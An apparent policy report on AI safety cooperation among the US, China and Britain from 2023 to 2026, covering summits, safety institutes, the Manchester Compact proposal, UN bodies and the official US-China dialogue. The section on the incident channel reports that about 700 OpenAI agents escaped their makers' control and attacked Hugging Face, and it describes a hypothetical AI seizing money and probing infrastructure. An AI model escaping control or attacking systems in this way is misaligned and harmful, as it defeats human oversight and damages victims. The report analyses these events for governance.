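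Their collection is now mainly of historical interest. China had not announced an AI safety institute when they wrote, but a group of leading Chinese AI thinkers had built one by June 2025. The contrast between American and Chinese proposals has dated less. A bill in the US Senate called for alliances on AI with "like-minded countries" that protected their research adequately, while the Chinese government wanted an institution within the United Nations. The Chinese and British experts in the 2024 interviews disagreed in much the same way about who should lead.

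*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, is a more recent collection of the same kind. MIRI has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. The collection includes Xue Lan, a prominent Chinese policy scholar, calling regional and bilateral agreements on AI "fragmented", and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who argued in April 2025 that the United States and China should build trust to deal with existential risks. As its title indicates, the collection was selected for promising signals, so it doesn't show how many discouraging ones there were.

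It is harder in China than elsewhere to tell how far such statements reveal what people think. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three senior scientists, notes that experts there generally avoid contradicting the Communist Party, and that some repeat messages officials have asked them to promote. But they have considerable freedom where the leadership has not settled on a view. Most of the remarks that Logogram cites were in Chinese, on Chinese platforms, and often to entirely Chinese audiences, so the speakers were probably not tailoring their views for foreigners.

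Leaders who sincerely worry about AI may still run institutions that do little safety research. One of the three, Huang Tiejun, chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. He signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in building more powerful models, and has since argued for faster work on defences. Yet, according to Logogram, his academy has not been a major producer of safety research. Zhou Bowen also talks about safety, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which he directs, supports one of China's largest groups of safety researchers. A foreign scientist looking for a partner would learn more from what the two institutions publish than from their leaders' speeches.

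Private conversations are not always franker. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* describes hosts "doing their best to make a favorable impression". The technicians seemed eager to exchange technical knowledge with the visitors. But the Beijing News suggested that the trip had convinced international experts of China's capacity for breakthroughs, and quoted an anonymous source who thought the visitors had less practical experience than the Chinese. Both the hosts and the press had purposes for the visit other than research.

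The best data on Chinese opinion come from students. China Brief's *Survey* describes an April 2024 poll of 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University. Eighty percent agreed that AI would do more good than harm. A version of *Survey* on the Effective Altruism Forum reports that 60.7% thought AI would not be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. About a quarter thought it would be developed safely whatever the level of cooperation.

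So the wish for cooperation extends beyond the few dozen people who attend dialogues. However, the students were at China's two leading universities, and most had presumably never tried to run a project with an American laboratory, so they could say whether cooperation was needed but not what attempting it was like.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Who took part | Method | Main barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
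| Xu and Castro | 19 experts in China and 5 in Britain, March to June 2024 | Private interviews | Geopolitics, named by 20 of 24 |
| Kimmel | 7 former US officials; 6 people from Track 2 or AI safety work; published September 2026 | Ratings of 12 topics for official talks | Not asked directly; former officials doubted that talks would make progress |
| Field and colleagues | 25 AI researchers, August and September 2025 | Private interviews | Not asked; a few remarks on differing national attitudes |
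| Saeri and colleagues | 272 experts, 17 of them from Asia, late 2025 | Anonymous survey in three rounds | Not asked; rated competition among the worst risks |
| Wasil and Durgin | US and Chinese officials and experts, up to 2024 | Hand-picked public statements | Not asked; countries favoured different forums |

Only Xu and Castro asked people directly what stands in the way of collaboration. Kimmel asked a closely related question, which was what could succeed. Both studies point to politics, although one reached mostly experts in China and the other reached former American officials. This agreement makes the finding stronger than it would be from either study alone. However, all the participants had either worked on international relations or agreed to an interview about them, which probably made them more likely to blame politics.

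The studies agree most about misuse. The experts in Xu and Castro's study raised it more consistently than any other risk of open models. Weapons and cyberattacks were also the most common choice when Saeri and colleagues asked experts for their top three concerns, though only 26.8% chose them. Kimmel adds that experts can discuss such dangers in technical terms, so misuse may be a better starting point for joint work than the intelligence explosion, which many researchers don't believe in. But details of how to misuse a model are among the hardest information to share with a rival.

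Some of the agreement may come from asking the same people twice. Ben Bucknall, who led the study of which safety research rivals could share, also co-authored the study by Saeri and colleagues. Most of that study's many co-authors contributed as panel members or in similar roles. The people who write about international AI safety know one another, recommend one another for interviews and read the same reports. Agreement among the five studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among five independent samples would be.

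None of the five studies includes accounts from scientists in all three countries of their attempts to work together. Collecting them would require asking people who had proposed a joint project, including those who gave up, the same questions in their own languages. This would be difficult to arrange, since a scientist whose university has just blocked a project may not want to discuss it with a stranger, but we would learn more about barriers from even 30 such accounts than from another few hundred ratings of risk.

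These methods are most likely to miss the language barrier. Field and colleagues searched in English and recruited at international conferences, so the Chinese researchers they could reach had already crossed it. Wasil and Durgin removed it themselves by translating. Kimmel notices part of the problem, which is that when Xi calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", he may mean that it should protect its users or that it should protect China's own technology from foreigners. An experienced diplomat knows to ask which he means, but researchers who have never read a Chinese paper on AI safety don't know what to ask about, and can't tell a survey what they have missed.

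## Britain as a go-between, from Bletchley Park to the proposed Manchester Compact

Several of the British experts interviewed in 2024 wanted a country like their own to lead international work on AI safety, while the Chinese experts wanted the United Nations to lead it. Britain had already made its first attempt to lead, and it has kept trying since. It has been fairly good at getting American and Chinese officials to meet, but joint technical work has been much harder.

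### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, held a summit at Bletchley Park on "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. His decision to invite China caused a row at home. Liz Truss, his predecessor, urged him to withdraw the invitation, but Sunak argued that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage every leading AI power. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the invitation as a strategic calculation that China's presence was critical.

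China attended the Bletchley Park summit and signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the United States, Britain, the European Union and 25 other countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank. The declaration acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and called for a global approach, but it didn't require any testing.

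The practical measures were separate from the declaration. Quartz reported a deal to vet companies' models before release and an agreement to convene a global panel of experts, inspired by the UN's climate panel. Chinese delegates attended the first day, when the governments issued the declaration, but were not in the smaller group that agreed with the companies on testing on the second day. Chinese scientists did help oversee the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the plan for a panel.

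So China could help to describe the dangers but not to examine unreleased models. Distrust would explain this, since anyone who tests a model early learns a good deal about what its maker can do. Unpredictable politics wouldn't account for the difference, because relations hadn't changed between the Wednesday and the Thursday.

The summit still had an effect in China. The Carnegie Endowment reported that by October 2024 Chinese leaders were repeatedly praising Bletchley's role in international AI governance. Singer and colleagues think that China's participation helped to make AI safety a respectable policy subject in Beijing, though one that ranked below economic growth. The summit's influence is hard to separate from that of other events in 2023. Prominent Chinese academics had signed a public warning about extinction from AI in May, and Beijing had published its own Global AI Governance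 Initiative a few weeks before the summit.

### A network of institutes without China

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes at Bletchley. A year later, the American institute became the first chair of the international network of AI safety institutes, which did not include China.

The American side then nearly collapsed. The institute's founding director resigned soon after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Washington had promised the network $11 million, including $3.8 million through its foreign aid agency, which the new administration largely dismantled. In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

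Both institutes had dropped "safety" from their names by June 2025, although Singer and colleagues note that the American one kept many of its core functions. The network continued, and in December 2025 it was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes its purpose as working out how to test advanced AI well, which a government can support whether or not it believes that AI might escape human control.

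The network lost money, a director and its old name because of a change of government in Washington, but its members kept testing models together. This is some evidence that collaboration can survive unpredictable politics, at least among allies. China has been absent from the start. It didn't join even when the network's purpose changed from agreeing on a list of dangers to developing a science of measurement, which might have been expected to be easier to share with a rival.

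### China's own institute, more or less

China presented its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris summit. It is a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research body. Another member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has little connection to AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support or represent the "development" half of the name.

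At a BAAI conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists responded warmly when the US-based physicist Max Tegmark raised the subject of AI safety institutes. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seemed to compete to become China's institute, and websites appeared that purported to represent one. A coalition spared the government from choosing between them. Its backers were respected abroad and had connections to Chinese officials. They included the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the policy scholar Xue Lan, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, who became its public advocate.

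Fu wrote that the association had government support, but Singer and colleagues could not establish which department had given it. In June 2025 they found no sign of dedicated staff, research teams or a budget, whereas Britain's institute had more than 100 full-time staff. The association's phone number and address were at Tsinghua. Its website seemed to exist only in English, so it is presumably meant for foreigners. Its name also puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

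CnAISDA therefore mainly represents China in international discussions and advises the government at home. It does not test models itself. Singer and colleagues think this arrangement suits a leadership that wants to take part in the discussion without imposing safety requirements that might slow Chinese companies.

CnAISDA's founders do seem to be worried about AI, though. In a paper it circulated in Paris, CnAISDA asked for early-warning thresholds for systems that could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". Yao had told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that if people did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated". France and India, by contrast, announced institutes at about the same time without discussing whether advanced AI might be hard to control. CnAISDA's founders may simply have accepted the kind of institute that the government was willing to support.

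### Whom should London call?

Suppose Britain's institute wants to run one of its hacking tests jointly with a Chinese partner. CnAISDA can speak for China but has nobody to run the test. CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI all evaluate models, though Singer and colleagues say the quality of this work is sometimes unclear. None of the three can make commitments for the others or for China. BAAI is also on the US Entity List, so a British agency that works closely with Washington would probably hesitate before sending it software.

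But this mismatch can't be the whole explanation. Singapore has worked with BAAI on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, without needing a matching Chinese body. The British institute has also approached Chinese organisations, according to Singer and colleagues.

The British institute's knowledge may be a bigger obstacle, because much of it comes from testing American companies' models, sometimes before release. A Chinese laboratory would probably value that knowledge above anything else Britain could offer, but Britain can't pass it on without risking its access to the models. As a go-between, Britain could share test methods, which are less sensitive, but not what it has learned by using them on the newest models.

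### London and Beijing since 2025

China Daily (2025) reported that in May 2025 the Chinese ambassador in London complained that some people in Britain "overstretch the concept of national security" and try to disrupt scientific exchanges. According to another China Daily report on the same speech, he recalled that China had sent a delegation to the 2023 summit, and he asked Britain to send a senior delegation to the AI conference in Shanghai in summer 2025.

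Six days after the speech, the two governments held what AI Safety in China calls their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI. *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records that the head of the ministry's arms control department chaired the meeting with an official from the British Foreign Office, so Beijing apparently treats AI at least partly as a matter for security negotiators. MLex's *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026) reports that the same two officials chaired a dialogue in Beijing exactly a year later, where the countries agreed to deepen cooperation on AI governance and development.

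Relations between Britain and China were improving in general. When Prime Minister Keir Starmer visited Beijing in January 2026, the two countries agreed to build a long-term strategic partnership and resume a high-level security dialogue (Zhang, 2026, *Starmer's China visit yields long list of positive outcomes*). In June his foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, named AI among the fields in which Britain wanted deeper cooperation, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026, *The 11th China-UK Strategic Dialogue Held in Beijing*). In Shenzhen, she then argued for international standards on AI safety and security (UK government, *Foreign Secretary completes landmark trip to China and India*).

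Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in July, and the British and Chinese governments both spoke of continuity. China's complaint also stayed the same. Foreign Minister Wang Yi had asked Cooper to define "security boundaries" reasonably, and he asked her successor, Ed Miliband, to keep security out of trade matters, according to Xinhua's *Chinese FM urges Britain to avoid imposing security implications* (2026).

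The contacts are regular but seem to involve little discussion of AI. When Burnham and President Xi spoke by phone on 8 September, Burnham raised Ukraine, Hong Kong and human rights, but the UK government's *PM call with President Xi of China* (2026) does not mention AI. The two official dialogues have apparently produced no joint safety test. British scientists who want to start one themselves also have to consider research-security rules. A government team had advised universities and institutes about these rules more than 3,800 times by November 2025, according to DSIT's *UK to advance targeted science cooperation with China* (2025).

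### The Manchester Compact

Two weeks after the call with Xi, Burnham told reporters that Britain could be an "honest broker" on AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). He cited Britain's relations with the European Union, the United States and China, and the expertise of its AI Security Institute. *Ed Davey calls for AI 'pause' as Burnham inks US-UK tech deal* (Alencar, 2026) reported that same week that he was signing a technology agreement with Washington. Britain may be close to the United States and still act as a broker, but China will notice that closeness.

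Burnham made the plan more specific before a committee of MPs on 30 November. He read from a letter in which the institute warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The institute also judged that current safety methods have "significant limitations", The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI. He will host G20 leaders in Manchester that November, according to Barker's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026).

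*We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out the proposal's four guardrails. AI must do what people want, and people must be able to notice when it goes wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. Finally, AI must serve good ends, such as medicine, and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

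Parts of the proposed compact could lead to scientific collaboration, though an agreement between governments is not itself scientific collaboration. The institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where the United States hands over the presidency. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and excluded none by name, so a Chinese laboratory could accept the offer if it is taken literally.

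The guardrail on independent checks is likely to cause the most trouble. Burnham told MPs that the experts might work inside AI companies, but didn't say which countries they would come from. Beijing would be very unlikely to admit British inspectors to DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, unless Chinese experts could enter Anthropic, and the American government would be just as unlikely to allow that. Britain can already test Chinese open-weight models without permission, but Burnham's main worry is AI that improves itself without human direction. This could happen inside a company long before it releases anything.

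Before the announcement, Burnham had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and he planned to call Sam Altman of OpenAI. All three are sensible people to ask about the newest models, but his office mentioned no Chinese developer. If Chinese developers see a draft only after the American ones have commented, it will look like allies are settling things among themselves first, a habit that a Chinese interviewee complained about in 2024.

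Choosing the G20 partly addresses that objection, since China and the United States are both members. In his call with Burnham, Xi named the G20 and the UN as places where China and Britain should coordinate, according to Xinhua's *Xi holds phone talks with British PM* (2026).

The United States may be harder to persuade. Deccan Herald reported that Trump boycotted the 2025 G20 summit in South Africa, alleging that the country persecuted white Afrikaners. The dispute had nothing to do with AI, but it shows how unpredictable politics can disrupt a forum. Trump has acknowledged some risks from AI, Stanciuc notes, but has also called warnings of an existential threat a "HOAX". *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which the G20 issued that September under the American presidency, opens entirely on productivity, competitiveness and growth. Burnham has about a year to persuade the same governments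 to put human control first, and the G20 works by consensus.

### The case for the United Nations

The UN now has an AI forum for governments and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members come from all five UN regions. In its first report, presented in July 2026, the panel warned that reliable ways of controlling AI agents lag behind the agents' fast-growing abilities (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). One of its two chairs, Yoshua Bengio, also leads the International AI Safety Report that Britain set up, so the British and UN efforts overlap more than the argument over who should lead suggests. The chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the panel's evidence.

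The forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It was the first international AI meeting to include all 193 UN member states. Organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments put capacity-building (helping countries to develop and use AI) first, while most other groups put safety first. The governments' priority is a problem for anyone who hopes the UN will organise safety research. Most UN members have no advanced AI company to inspect, and many have people who are still offline.

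The United States took part at a low level, with a White House science adviser speaking about adoption, economic growth and liberty. It had already rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralised control" over AI, as Deccan Herald reported in 2025. That objection doesn't really apply to the panel, which controls nothing because it makes no recommendations. But without American support, neither the panel nor the dialogue can do much about American models.

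Experts at a forum summarised by Tanner and colleagues were broadly positive about Geneva, although some found the discussion abstract. They doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve anything substantial unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific issues. One speaker thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions. The panel has a three-year mandate, but the dialogue may meet only once more, in New York in May 2027, unless the General Assembly extends it.

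China says the UN should be central, but it is also building its own body. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters, and a year later 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Chinese officials contrast it with exclusive clubs. Speakers at the same forum observed that no Western country and few African ones had joined, and said it was more about appearances than clear commitments. The United States has gathered 24 signatories for Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. Several of the experts feared that the two groups would divide the discussion into camps.

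A smaller Chinese proposal may matter more to scientists. At a summit organised by the UN's telecommunications agency in July 2026, CAICT invited organisations around the world to pool their resources for evaluating AI models. CAICT belongs to CnAISDA and tests models itself, which makes it a plausible technical partner for Britain's institute, but it made the offer through the UN.

### Is Britain too Western to mediate?

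The Chinese interviewees who saw Britain as part of the American side had good reasons. Britain's institute tests American models alongside American colleagues, in a network that has never included China. Even the Bletchley summit, Britain's best effort at mediation, ended with a testing deal that left China out.

However, China's government has acted more flexibly than the interviewees' unanimity suggests. It sent a delegation to Bletchley, signed the declaration and later praised the result. CnAISDA made its debut at a summit in France, outside the UN. Chinese officials have complained more about British security limits on trade and research than about Britain's wish to lead, and Britain could adjust those limits more easily than its alliance with the United States. China's preference for the UN seems to be much more a view about who should make the rules than a condition for attending.

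The UN has a stronger claim than the G20 to represent everyone, but the United States barely engages with it. The G20 includes all three countries, but Britain will chair it for only a year. Britain could work through both. The paper that CnAISDA circulated in Paris proposed making the UN the central place for consultation while AI safety institutes shared their methods with one another. Britain could do something similar by taking its draft standards to the UN dialogue in May 2027, six months before the Manchester summit. It would lose some control over the text, but the Chinese government might feel that it had been consulted.

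Who writes those standards may matter even more. If British and American evaluators write every test, their Chinese colleagues will have good reason to see the standards as imposed by the other side. A single test procedure written jointly with CAICT or the Shanghai AI Laboratory would be a modest step, but it would bring China into the kind of work it missed on the second day at Bletchley. Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to a dialogue of their own, so they may not need Britain to carry political messages, but its help with joint tests could still be useful.

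## The official US-China talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials have met on and off about AI, without British help, since May 2024. The delegations have become far more senior, but the two governments have put very little in writing. After the first meeting, neither seems to have named a technical expert among its delegates.

| Meeting | Who led | Technical experts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
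| Geneva, May 2024 | US National Security Council and State Department; Chinese foreign ministry | On the American side | No joint text |
| Beijing, May 2026 | The two presidents, with the US Treasury prominent on AI | None reported | A promise of further talks |
| New York, September 2026 | US Treasury; a Chinese vice-premier | None reported | A dialogue, and an American proposal for an alert system |
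| Washington, September 2026 | The two presidents | None reported | The dialogue and an incident channel, which both governments announced |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | The two presidents | None reported | An understanding on military AI, as the US Treasury secretary described it |

### Geneva, May 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to start talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, and officials held the first session in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side.

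The session achieved little. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, blames a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese foreign-policy officials. Brookings described the same mismatch, but both accounts come from American sources. The American side wanted to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese side wanted export controls lifted.

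China's official statement after the meeting listed officials responsible for science, industry, the internet and economic planning alongside the diplomats. The Chinese delegation was therefore broader than the American accounts suggest, although an official from a science ministry may never have tested an AI model. The statement supports Singer's account of China's aims, since it recorded a protest against American restrictions on China's AI industry and called for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI.

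China's choice of delegates was probably more a result of the disagreement over US chip export controls than a cause of it, since a government that wants to change another country's trade policy has little reason to send engineers. Engineers from a testing laboratory would have followed the American presentations more easily, but Beijing would still have wanted the chips. Singer uses the phrase "chips for safety" for a possible bargain in which the United States would ease its controls and China would promise stronger safety measures. Washington rejected that bargain in 2024, and Singer thinks it should keep rejecting it.

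### Two years without a second round

The two governments never held a second round of talks under Biden. In the nearly six months between the Geneva meeting and the American election, nobody settled what another meeting would be about, so Trump's return can explain only the later part of the gap.

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts. The promise was narrow and required no joint work.

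By spring 2026 both countries had more reason to talk. Anthropic's Mythos model, released to a limited group in April, showed unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks, and Chow reported that this raised concern at high levels in Washington and Beijing. Singer adds that US Treasury Secretary Bessent had warned that AI could help attackers hit American banks on a large scale. In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results resembled his company's. Singer concludes that both sides had come to worry about extreme risks, so the conversation that failed in Geneva might now succeed.

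### Beijing, May 2026

Trump met Xi in Beijing on 14 May 2026. Bessent had named weaponisation and runaway AI as risks for the leaders to consider, according to *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an opinion column in Townhall.

The summit produced no plan for dealing with either. Trump said he had discussed "standard guardrails" with Xi. Gizmodo called the official talk about AI generic and Bessent's stated aim of getting the most innovation with the highest level of safety "meaningless". Senior officials suggested that the governments were considering regular talks on AI risk, but The Next Web reported that no schedule, working group or signed text had emerged. The two sides had agreed to talk again, but in July Chow still found few details about how they would do so.

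Washington set far more precise terms for chip sales. It had cleared ten Chinese buyers to order the H200, a second-tier AI chip from Nvidia. The Next Web reported that sales to China could not exceed half of Nvidia's American sales, that an independent laboratory headquartered in the United States had to verify every shipment, and that buyers had to certify that the chips had no military use. The deal also included a 25% revenue share. Officials could therefore design detailed checks on technology they did not trust China with, but they had not yet tried to do so for safety testing.

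### New York and Washington, September 2026

Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who runs Chinese economic policy, on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York for the eighth round of US-China trade consultations. According to *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (Guancha, 2026), a Chinese summary of an Axios report published before the meeting, the two would spend several hours on AI, trade, rare earths and other economic matters. Bessent expected to discuss both open-weight and closed models.

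Afterwards he told reporters that the AI dialogue now existed and might meet again in two months. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that he also said the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Bessent called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, also thought it was a success, but mainly because the two sides had promised to keep talking.

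Four days later, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first only under that mechanism, since diplomats had run the Geneva talks. Wallstreetcn's Chinese-language report of the same briefing, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, names He and Bessent as the leads. Neither report mentions scientists or a body that tests models.

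Xi then made a state visit to Washington. He urged safeguards on AI while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). This nearly reversed the two sides' positions at the Geneva talks, where the Americans had pressed for a discussion of extreme risks.

Late on 25 September, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for incidents. The next exchange was due by November. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed all of this in its own words the next day. The two announcements are the strongest written evidence from the 2026 talks.

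It is unclear whether the AI dialogue is separate from the trade talks. The American name for it suggests that it is, but the Chinese commerce ministry had said it would pursue follow-up work within the trade mechanism. If the trade talks broke down, American officials might expect the AI dialogue to continue while their Chinese counterparts considered it suspended too.

The White House was also wary of its own agreement. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". This doesn't rule out scientific collaboration, because the two countries' laboratories could exchange test methods without creating a global authority. But an American official proposing a common testing standard would have to word it carefully.

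### What the incident channel would have to do

Nobody has publicly defined an "incident". Bessent said in an interview that he wanted the two sides to discuss protocols for runaway agents and for non-state actors, including those operating in cyberspace, according to a summary in now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. As of 17 November, public statements had not named who would staff the channel or explained what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

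The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows why the definition matters. About 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on the company. Developers around the world, including in China, use its platform to share AI models. Under a rule that covers only threats to national security, a US official could in good faith have decided either to call Beijing or not to. The agents had escaped their makers' control, and Chinese developers had good reason to want to know. But the victim was not Chinese, and an early call would have revealed to a rival much about what OpenAI's agents could do.

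Lawfare describes a clearer case for a hotline, in which an American autonomous system malfunctions or loses contact with the rest of its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military wants to tell the Chinese military that the system's behavior is unintended. In another scenario, an AI system built in a third country starts gathering money on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure, and the two governments may have only minutes to respond.

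The United States and China already have a hotline between their capitals and a defence telephone link. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of recommendations written before the September agreement, argues that a dedicated channel should improve on these in speed, expertise, protocols and resilience. Scientists could provide the expertise. An officer who handles encounters between warships may not know what to ask about stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a garbled answer could do more harm than no answer.

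The governments would also depend on companies, which usually learn of an incident first. Someone has to decide that the incident is serious enough to report. The warning then has to pass from the company to its own government, from there to the other government, and finally to the hospital or bank in danger. A good telephone line between the governments therefore isn't enough. If each of the four steps worked 80% of the time, to use an invented figure, the warning would get through only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private-sector involvement was a key element missing from the plan.

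Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University was more hopeful. He said the channel requires only that both countries admit they are vulnerable, and does not depend on strategic trust. It would need named contacts, agreed classes of incident and emergency procedures. Drafting the incident classes would be a good first job for technical experts from both countries, because they could work from past incidents that are already public.

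### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November Bessent said that the coming leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported plans to share testing methods and set up the direct alert channel. A fuller version of the story, ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), reported that Bessent expected the exchange to cover how each side evaluates advanced models before release. This was the closest the official talks had come to proposing scientific collaboration.

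Trump and Xi met on 19 November during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Trump rejected global regulation of AI and Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

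It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. The Reuters report describes the leaders' meeting but mentions no separate AI session, delegates or exchange of testing methods. Other news reports up to early December don't seem to describe such a session either. The two governments may count the presidents' conversation as the round, officials may have met without announcing it, or the session may be late.

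Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the military understanding. Neither government has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The Lima promise of 2024 covered only nuclear weapons, but both governments had published it. Bessent's version covers far more, though its exact scope depends on what counts as a "major" action.

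### Why the Treasury leads

A senior American official told Axios, with good reason, that it made sense for Bessent to lead on AI because he and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, already handled relations with China.

As a vice-premier, He Lifeng could probably get several ministries to agree if he wanted a Chinese laboratory to compare test results with an American one. Yang Tao, as a department head, would have had to ask each ministry. Bessent has similar advantages in Washington. According to Guancha's summary, he had helped to calm a dispute between Anthropic and the White House, and people in the industry saw him as a pragmatist whom private companies trusted. That trust matters if the talks are ever to draw on what the companies know.

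The trade channel also works. When He, Bessent and Greer spoke by video on 6 November, China protested about recent American trade restrictions, and the two sides then agreed to keep using the mechanism, according to Xinhua's *何立峰与美国财政部长贝森特、贸易代表格里尔举行视频通话* (2026). Ten days later the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. The presidents still met three days after that. The two countries might have cancelled a small, separate dialogue on AI safety over such disputes, since neither would have lost much by doing so.

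But AI safety is a minor subject in a trade negotiation. Xinhua's account of the November call does not mention AI, although the next round of the dialogue was due that month. Trade officials' job is also to bargain. When the same people discuss tariffs, chips and safety tests, one side can easily end up offering a safety test in return for a concession, which is what Washington wanted to avoid in Geneva.

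Finance officials also don't test models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation does this for the US, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces the chip controls. Bessent and He could stay in charge and appoint a small working group of evaluators under them. The evaluators could meet between summits and refer only the decisions they couldn't make themselves to the politicians.

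### Chips, distillation and delay

China's main complaint is that American talk of safety is a cover for containment. In September, an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave China new grounds for this complaint. He called for a slowdown in AI development for safety reasons and wrote that pacing it globally would require cooperation with China. But he also wanted the United States to slow China's progress, partly by keeping the controls on chips. ABC News reported that Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, described the essay as "packed with containment provisions targeting China".

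Amodei evidently both sincerely fears runaway AI and wants the United States to stay ahead, but from Beijing it is hard to tell him from someone who only wants to stay ahead. The chip controls make cooperation look like a request that the weaker party accept its position. When the Townhall columnist once reminded a Chinese counterpart in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union had built up nuclear coordination over more than a decade, the counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union."

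The Americans complain of theft through distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The developer doesn't need access to the strong model's inner workings. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but American companies accuse Chinese ones of doing it to theirs without permission.

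On 8 September 2026, twelve days before the New York meeting, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" of this kind. The six included DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. Lim and Kok reported that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. China called the accusation "groundless".

This dispute directly affects safety research. Testing a model for failures, like copying it, involves sending it thousands of unusual questions and storing the answers. A safety researcher in Shanghai could therefore be hard to distinguish from an engineer who is copying the model when the company's software monitors usage. American companies already restrict access from China, and the accusations give them a reason to refuse exceptions. In a joint test, each side could avoid this problem by running the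 same questions on its own models and sharing only the scores, but each would have to trust the other's scores.

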